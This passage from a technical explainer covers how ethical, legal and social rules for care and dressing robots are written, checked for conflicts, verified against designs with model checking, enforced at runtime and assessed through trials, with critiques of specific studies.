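The dressing robot's 31 rules had more exceptions than those of any other system, yet the software took only about 20 seconds to check them and found just one conflict and one real insufficiency. These rules had already been reviewed, whereas SLEECVAL found four conflicts in the first draft of a much smaller set of dressing rules, so the result doesn't show that dressing is an easy subject for rule writers. The software could also test only the concerns that the participants had listed.

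Participants dismissed three of the four dressing concerns that the software reported. Feng and colleagues attribute such false alarms, across the systems, to concerns that people had worded too broadly. Some decisions, though, depended on values. Participants had to discuss, for example, whether it was bad that patients could disconnect their health sensors. No patients took part, though one might have had a firm opinion on this. All the participants co-wrote the paper, but none helped develop the software.

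A fault report is only useful if people can understand it. An early version of LEGOS-SLEEC printed every measure at every moment, and the *LEGOS-SLEEC* paper tests a version that shows only the relevant ones. For the conflict between ALMI's fall and smoke rules, the new version cut the list from 15 values to 3. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer each resolved one conflict with the old version and one with the new. All four were faster with the new version, but each person's second conflict came from a different system. On the ALMI conflict, the doctor, using the old version, was faster than both people using the new one.

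### What language models add

The checking software treats the names of events and measures as labels without meaning. It can't infer from them that a person who assents must be responsive, or that a door cannot open and close at the same moment. Feng, Marsso and colleagues give the example of a robot that must both mute its notifications and send the user a warning when its battery is low. The software reports no conflict because it treats the two as unrelated events, although a person would see at once that the warning will not get through.

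They asked GPT-4 to suggest such relations from the names alone. It had to justify each answer before giving it, which seemed to make the answers more consistent. A program then removed suggestions that contradicted one another, and four of the people who wrote the rules judged the rest.

Across the nine systems, the model suggested 103 relations, and a majority of the judges accepted 53. Adding these to the rules exposed six vacuous conflicts and seven redundancies that were new. The manual review and the earlier check had both missed all six conflicts. None of the 13 faults was in the rules for either home robot. The model suggested five correct relations for ALMI, which exposed no new faults, and no relations for the dressing robot. That robot has 96 named events and measures, so it is hard to believe that none are related. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, and a current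 one would probably do better.

In the same paper, a lawyer and a doctor wrote rules for Casper, a robot that supports people with dementia at home. They followed a structured method, without software to check the result, and produced 57 rules. The researchers later found 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies among them. In 22 of the conflicts, a rule could never apply without leading to a breach. A philosopher and a psychologist wrote rules for the same robot with the checking software, and finished with 26 rules and no remaining faults. Checking at least doubled the time required. The pairs had different expertise, so the software may not explain the whole difference, but the first pair's result shows that a thorough method can still produce a set of rules that no robot could follow.

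Language models can also explain a fault once the software has found it. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) presents a tool that gives a model the rules, a description of the robot and the trace from FDR. The model describes the situation in ordinary English, identifies the type of error and suggests two repairs.

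In a test, two small groups of experts in fields such as law, ethics and psychology each had 25 minutes to repair a rule set with four planted faults.

| Rule set | Help from a model | Faults repaired | Time | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI | No | 2 of 4 | Ran out | 6 |
| ALMI | Yes | 4 of 4 | 12.5 minutes | 4 |
| Forest drone | No | 2 of 4 | Ran out | 8 |
| Forest drone | Yes | 4 of 4 | 25 minutes | 6 |

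The researchers report that help from the model cut the average time to repair a fault by 63%. That is a large effect, but it comes from two groups, both of which worked with the model first and without it second. Practice should have made the second task easier, so the order may have hidden part of the benefit, unless the participants were tired by then. Participants found the explanations useful and felt more confident, but some of the suggested rules contained syntax errors.

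Syntax errors are less worrying because the software will reject the rule. A well-formed suggestion can remove the conflict but weaken the protection the rule was meant to provide. For example, deleting ALMI's refusal clause would end its conflict with the smoke alarm. Kleijwegt and colleagues would have counted that as a success because they measured only time, attempts and faults repaired.

Developers can guard against this by recording which value each rule serves. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* proposes a method that treats values as goals alongside the system's practical ones and derives the rules from these goals. A reviewer considering a suggested repair to the fall rule can then see from the record that the refusal clause protects autonomy. The reviewer should list "the robot calls despite a clear refusal,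 with no fire" as a concern and run the check again before accepting the change.

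## Testing whether the robot keeps the rules

A robot may break its rules even if they have no conflicts or gaps. Its engineers may misread a rule, give another task priority over it or build an arm that reacts too slowly. They can check the design for such mistakes before the robot is built, and they can add software that applies the rules while the robot is working. To learn whether users feel respected by a robot that keeps every rule, the engineers have to ask them.

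### Comparing a design with the rules

Engineers can draw a robot's control software in RoboChart, a diagram language for robotics. A diagram consists mainly of states, such as "idle" and "dressing", and arrows labelled with the event or condition that moves the robot from one state to the next. Engineers can also add time limits. A program translates the diagram into tock-CSP, the timed notation that also defines the exact meaning of SLEEC rules. The model checker FDR then searches the design's behaviours for one that breaks a rule, and prints the trace if it finds one.

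Calinescu and colleagues explain that standard comparisons don't suit this purpose because they can't separate what the robot does for its task from what it does to perceive its surroundings. A robot doesn't need a thermometer to follow a rule that applies above a certain temperature, since the home's heating system could supply the reading. The check therefore treats measures, such as temperature, differently from other events. Once a design has passed, other tools can turn the diagram into program code, which avoids mistakes in copying it by hand.

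Model checking of home robots is older than SLEEC rules. In the 2010s, a British project called Trustworthy Robotic Assistants applied it to Care-O-bot, a wheeled robot assistant. Care-O-bot's developers had grouped its control rules into behaviours, and the researchers modelled these behaviours to check whether the rules worked as intended. A SLEEC check instead compares the design with a separate set of rules, which lawyers, ethicists or users may have written.

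### A fall while the robot fetches ingredients

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the check with a possible design for ALMI. Its engineers have accidentally given the current task priority over emergencies. Under the original fall rule, the robot must call emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, if the person assents. The checker returns a trace that counts time in one-minute ticks:

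| Minutes after the robot finds him | What happens |
|---|---|
| −1 | Meal time comes. The user is free, so the robot tells him. |
| 0 | The robot starts fetching ingredients and finds him on the floor. |
| 3 | It abandons the ingredients. |
| 4 | The time limit arrives, and the robot has not called. |
| 5 | He assents, and the robot calls emergency support. |

The robot keeps fetching the ingredients for three minutes, gives up, and takes two more minutes to make the call. The design breaks the rule when the fifth minute passes without a call.

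To repair the design, the engineers must let a fall interrupt any task that is not urgent. If the robot dropped the ingredients at once but kept the other delay, it would call after two minutes and pass the test. The engineers should still find out what causes that delay and why the robot checks for the man's assent only at the end of it. They also have to decide what the robot does with a knife it is carrying, because the fall rule doesn't cover that.

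The four minutes start when the robot finds the man. If he falls in the bathroom and the robot finds him an hour later, it can call 64 minutes after the fall and still keep the rule. An assessor who wants to know how long a person would lie there has to time the robot from the fall.

One-minute ticks are also coarse. Two events four ticks apart in the model can be almost five minutes apart on a real clock. Getir Yaman and colleagues use one-second ticks, which are more exact, but the check takes longer because there are more ticks to count.

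### A dressing robot with two jobs at once

Getir Yaman and colleagues also checked a design for a dressing robot. One part of its software controls dressing while another, running at the same time, handles falls and requests to open the curtains. Experts had agreed on 16 consistent rules, but Yaman's team checked only the five that concerned things this design could do. The design satisfied four of them.

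It broke the rule for abandoned dressing. Under this rule, the robot gives the user two minutes to agree to another try, and calls support only after that, if she assents. An engineer had separately given the robot one minute to complete a support call after a fall. The checker found this trace:

```
UserFallen, DressingStarted, assentToSupportCalls.true,
CallSupport, roomTemperature.-2, DressingAbandoned
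```

The user falls and assents to a call, so the robot has one minute to complete it. But the user had also started dressing and stopped, and the rule for abandoned dressing blocks any support call for two minutes. The temperature of −2 degrees is irrelevant to the fault. An engineer who tested falls and dressing separately would miss the problem, because it occurs only when the two overlap.

A domain expert agreed that the one-minute limit on calling for help was too strict, and the researchers' remedy was to relax it. A woman who has fallen would then wait longer for help because the robot had also stopped dressing her. The researchers call the limit an extra requirement, but their published fall rule contains the same limit, so a slower call would still break that rule. It would be better to let the robot call about a fall during the two-minute wait.

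Another problem in the trace is that the robot starts dressing someone who has just fallen, which none of the rules printed in the paper forbids. After a fall, the design also has the robot decide whether to call support and then open the curtains without checking whether the user is dressed. This could expose an undressed woman on the floor to the street. The design still passed the curtains rule because that rule covers only requests to open them.

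A robot can also pass because a rule is badly written. The fall rule requires a support call "unless not assentToSupportCalls unless emergency". The researchers explain that the robot needs assent only if there is no emergency. But in their rule language, an exception with no response of its own cancels the rule. The rule therefore doesn't require a call in an emergency, and a robot that ignored every emergency would still pass.

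The paper's account of the curtains is also inconsistent. It describes a design that refuses requests from highly distressed users, but reports that the design keeps a rule requiring the robot to open the curtains for them. Either the description or the result must be wrong. An assessor should therefore read the diagram as well as the list of passes.

Assessors can practise on the dressing robot example in *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026), which covers the whole process from finding rules to checking a design. The software and models are in a public repository, UoY-RoboStar's *SLEEC-tutorial*, so anyone can repeat the checks. In one permitted sequence of events, a dressed and moderately distressed user asks for the curtains to be open. The robot checks whether the user is dressed and how distressed they are, then opens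 the curtains one time unit later. Two checks of the design pass and a third fails, and assessors can step through the failure in the model checker FDR.

A developer who claims to have verified a robot should be able to hand over a similar package. The assessor can then plant a fault, for example by removing the robot's check for assent, and run the verification again. If the design still passes, the verification wasn't testing the rule that requires assent.

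### Recalculating the risk during dressing

A check made in advance relies on fixed assumptions, but sleeves catch more often on some people than on others. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) proposes a robot that revises its estimates as it works. Its model assigns probabilities to transitions between ten states, including dressing, a possible snag, an undetected snag that gets worse, asking the user for help, freeing the garment without help, and aborting. The targets come from a hazard analysis and include aborting in at most 10% of cases and completing the dressing in at least 90%.

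The robot combines its earlier estimate of each probability with what it has observed:

new estimate = *c* ÷ (*c* + *k*) × earlier estimate + *k* ÷ (*c* + *k*) × average of *k* observations

The constant *c* sets how much weight the earlier estimate gets, and the average gives recent observations more weight than old ones. If the robot starts by expecting a snag 10% of the time, *c* is 10, and its first ten observations average 40%, its new estimate is 25%.

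Model checking can be slow, so engineers use it beforehand to derive formulas, and the robot only has to insert the latest estimates. If the risk of a bad outcome passes a limit, the robot moves more gently, slows down or stops. One formula gives the probability *P* that a snag gets worse undetected. Let *d* be the chance that the robot detects a possible snag in a given step, and *w* the chance that it keeps watching the snag without acting. With the published values for everything else, the model works like this:

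- The robot can miss a snag in the first step, with probability 0.9 − *d*, or in the second after a normal first step, with probability 0.1 × (0.9 − *d*).
- It can detect a snag and then lose track of it, with probability *d* × (0.12 − *w*).
- It can respond to the snag, with probability 0.88*d*. It then starts again sooner or later, with the same risk *P* as before.

Adding these gives an equation for *P*, which has this solution:

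```
P = 1.1(0.9 - d) + d(0.12 - w) + 0.88dP
P = (99 - 98d - 100dw) / (100 - 88d)
```

If *w* is 0.1, raising *d* from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts the risk from 43% to 9%. Rafiq and colleagues rightly conclude that modest improvements in detection help a great deal. But they also write that the risk rises with *w*, when in their formula it falls. With *d* at 0.8, the risk is 56% when *w* is 0.05 and 43% when *w* is 0.1. A programmer who relied on their statement about *w* would make the robot more cautious at the wrong times.

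The limits also need work. The paper labels any risk of an undetected snag below 50% as safe, but in its model every such snag leads to an abort, and the robot is allowed to abort in at most 10% of cases. The 90% target for completion is too easy because the model starts again after every abort, so it eventually completes the dressing. A robot that aborted nine times and succeeded on the tenth would meet the target. The target should apply to each attempt.

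The researchers calculated these results from values they chose, not from measurements taken during dressing. The same team had tested the robot's lower-level responses to snags and discomfort in physical trials, but the risk model covers only snags. In the model, the robot returns home after an abort. There is no state for a user left with one arm in a sleeve, so an assessor should ask who finishes dressing her and whether she can cover herself in the meantime.

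### Enforcing rules on a working robot

Users change their minds and staff revise rules after a robot has gone into service. SLEEC@run.time, the enforcement software that De Sanctis and colleagues developed, keeps the rules separate from the robot's main program, so staff can replace them while the robot is running. It works in four steps. Suppose a patient in the rehabilitation centre stops exercising early:

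1. The monitor turns the robot's readings into conditions that the rules mention, here that the patient is not exercising and has done fewer repetitions than expected.
2. The rule model, an executable version of the rules, works out which clause applies.
3. It returns an obligation, here to encourage the patient.
4. The executor translates the obligation into tasks, such as speaking a sentence, and the robot carries these out ahead of anything else it had planned.

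The researchers can also specify pairs of obligations that must never occur together, such as opening and closing the same door.

The software was tested on 750 cases with random conditions, and its output matched the correct obligations worked out for each one. The robot received the obligation an average of 76.1 milliseconds after the conditions changed, and the longest delay was 104 milliseconds. The rule model took only 1.68 milliseconds, and most of the remaining time was spent passing messages and updating data.

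The researchers then tested 110 artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses. The rule model's processing time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. The largest rule set they found in earlier work had 39 rules for a driverless car, and a set of that size took about 15 milliseconds to process. Speed should therefore not be a problem for care robots, whose rule sets are no larger.

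The perfect score is good evidence that the software executes the rules correctly. With no errors in 750 random cases, the true error rate for such cases is probably below 3 ÷ 750, or 0.4%. But the researchers supplied the conditions directly instead of letting the robot sense them, so the test could not catch sensing errors, such as a camera miscounting repetitions. They also derived the expected answers from the same reading of the rules that the software uses, so the score is not evidence that the rules are ethically sound. For example, under that reading, an awake patient at risk of dangerously low blood sugar gets only a reminder to eat, and a test of that case would count the reminder as correct.

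The 76.1-millisecond delay ends when the robot receives its instruction. The robot must then reach a state in which it can safely change what it is doing, and then carry out the instruction. If it is dressing a patient whose arm is halfway into a sleeve, these steps could take much longer than the calculation.

De Sanctis and colleagues also tested one rule, about exercise, on a humanoid robot called ARI, and the robot carried out the correct obligations. The prototype did not yet implement time limits, so it could not have enforced the centre's mealtime rule, which requires the robot to alert a nurse if it fails to wake a patient within five minutes.

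In the 750 cases, the rules ran on a separate computer that the robot reached over Wi-Fi. An assessor of such a system should disconnect the computer and see what the robot does without its rules. If staff can replace the rules at any time, the assessor also needs a record of which version the robot used each day.

### Building exceptions into the program

Casadei and colleagues propose CO-SLEEC, which puts the rules inside the robot's program. It uses context-oriented programming, in which one function has several versions and the current circumstances determine which one runs. The function for a curtain request would have a basic version that opens the curtains and another version for each exception. One part of the software detects changes in the circumstances and selects the version that the next request will run.

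A reviewer can trace each exception in the written rule to its code, which is harder when conditions are scattered through the program. Changing what the robot does still means changing the program, whereas SLEEC@run.time can load a new rule that uses the robot's existing abilities. Casadei and colleagues have implemented CO-SLEEC for ROS, a widely used robotics framework, but report no experiment. A good first test is a user who is dressed but distressed, because the paper's prose and its formula lead to different results for her. Another useful test is to have someone undress just before asking, to check whether the robot selects the version too late.

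### When a learned model moves the arm

Engineers can't draw a neural network trained to pull a sleeve up someone's arm as a set of states and transitions in RoboChart. They can model the software that controls when the network starts and stops, but not every movement the network might make. Recent work therefore puts a simpler program around the network and checks that program instead.

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) pairs a robot's unverified control system with a small safety program that oversees it. The researchers tried this on a four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. The safety program stops the robot when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. A model checker explored every way the safety program itself could run, not just a diagram of it, and confirmed that it met this requirement. The researchers then tested the whole robot in simulation and in a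 laboratory. The robot's navigation was conventional rather than learned, but the safety program doesn't depend on how the control system makes decisions.

A dressing robot couldn't use the same requirement, because it has to touch the user. Stopping isn't always safe either, since an arm that freezes while a collar is tight leaves the user caught. Benjumea and colleagues recommend their approach for structured places with well-defined hazards, and it would be much harder to apply in a bedroom with a moving person. They also don't verify how the robot processes its sensor data.

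Calinescu and colleagues suggest that ALMI's developers label training examples by whether the robot keeps or breaks the rules, for instance in falls where the person does or does not assent. They also suggest adding guardrails, separate checks that block forbidden actions while the robot works and that can be changed without retraining. They give no results for either measure. Labelled examples may make good behaviour more likely, but only a guardrail can stop the robot when the network gets something wrong. De Sanctis and colleagues say SLEEC@run.time could also work with a learned planner, although their 750 cases used simulated robot actions.

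All these checks need the robot's actions to be labelled. A guardrail can block "open the curtains" or "send a picture" because each requires a command to the curtain motor or the video link. A network that moves the robot's arm produces only a stream of motor instructions, with no label to show that the robot is carrying on after the user said stop. Developers have to build a detector that recognises this from the force on the sleeve and the user's voice, and the detector will make mistakes.

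Privacy rules are therefore easier than touch rules to enforce from outside a learned controller. Developers can deny the controller direct access to the shutter, the video link and the curtains. A force limit and a stop command that bypass the controller protect the user from harmful touch better than training alone. Retraining the controller may change how the robot moves, so developers need to repeat the physical tests afterwards.

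### A checklist for assessors

An assessor can ask for evidence at each step from the first principles to the working robot.

| Step | What to ask for | Good evidence | Not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Who took part, and what they disagreed about | Changes that users' objections led to | A list of values |
| Law | The duty or exception behind each legal rule | A named legal ground for every transfer of health data | "Complies with the GDPR" |
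| Rules | Time limits, and the intended reading of "unless" | The robot's correct response to each combination of exceptions | English wording alone |
| Measures | Error rates for each detector | Tests at home with people like the users | Average accuracy on healthy volunteers |
| Rule set | The concerns and purposes that the check covered | A check run after the last change to the rules | No reported faults, but no listed concerns |
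| Design | Which rules the check covered, and which it left out | Files for repeating the check, which catches a planted fault | "Formally verified" |
| Working robot | Timed tests of every urgent rule | Independent video of staged emergencies | Simulated sensor readings |
| Stored data | Every place that holds pictures | A search for a test picture after its deletion date | The robot's own deletion log |
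| Updates | Versions of the rules, software and learned models | Repeated tests after each change | Approval of an earlier version |

The assessor should stage the emergencies while the robot is busy. To test ALMI's fall rule, a helper could put a mannequin on the floor while the robot is fetching pasta and measure how long the robot then takes to call for help. In other runs, the helper should put the mannequin behind a door or where the robot has just looked, or turn the radio on. An actor can answer the robot's questions, sometimes unclearly, and the call should go to a test number.

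A few successful runs are only weak evidence that a robot keeps the rules. If a robot completes *n* independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate under those conditions is probably below about 3 ÷ *n*. About 300 runs without a failure would therefore support a claim that the robot fails in fewer than 1 in 100 falls, while 30 would support only a claim of fewer than 1 in 10. An assessor who can do only 30 runs should use them to test the most dangerous situations and report the weaker figure.

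Engineers can learn from differences in how the model, the simulation and the real robot behave. Chakraborty and colleagues describe earlier work on a factory robot that handed objects to people, in which researchers combined model checking, simulation and experiments. If ALMI takes two minutes to call in the model but six in the kitchen, the model is missing something, and every other time limit the engineers checked with it is also in doubt.

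### Trials that still need users

None of the evaluations above measured whether users felt that the robot respected their privacy or dignity. The design checks and Rafiq and colleagues' calculations involved no users, and the 750 cases used generated conditions. The laboratory studies of robot dressing asked participants for ratings, but not about privacy or dignity.

The curtains rule would be a good one to test first. Each participant would use two versions of the robot, in random order. One would refuse an undressed user's request, as in the published rule, and the other would warn her and ask whether to go ahead. Participants could wear ordinary clothes under a dressing gown and treat taking it off as undressing, so nobody would have to be naked in front of researchers. Afterwards, someone who had not built the robot would ask them in private whether they had felt exposed, overruled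 or patronised. The researchers should also record whether each participant got what she wanted, because a polite person may rate a robot well even if it ignored her.

A trial should test whether people feel free to refuse the robot, because many of the rules treat a yes as permission. Participants would sometimes have a reason to refuse a garment, a video call or a message to a relative, and the researchers would count how often participants agreed anyway.

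People who need help with dressing have to take part in the tests, including some with dementia. A participant who cannot answer questions can still show distress. Carers who know her could describe her usual signs of distress beforehand, then watch recordings without knowing which version of the robot was helping her. Filming her also creates a privacy problem, so the researchers need a legal basis for it, her agreement if she can give it, and a date for deleting the recordings.

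A trial should compare the robot's care with the care each participant would otherwise get, whether from a trusted carer or from a different agency worker each morning. It should run for several weeks, because a warning that seems considerate at first may be irritating by the third week. The results should include participants who leave early, since they may be the ones the robot treated worst.
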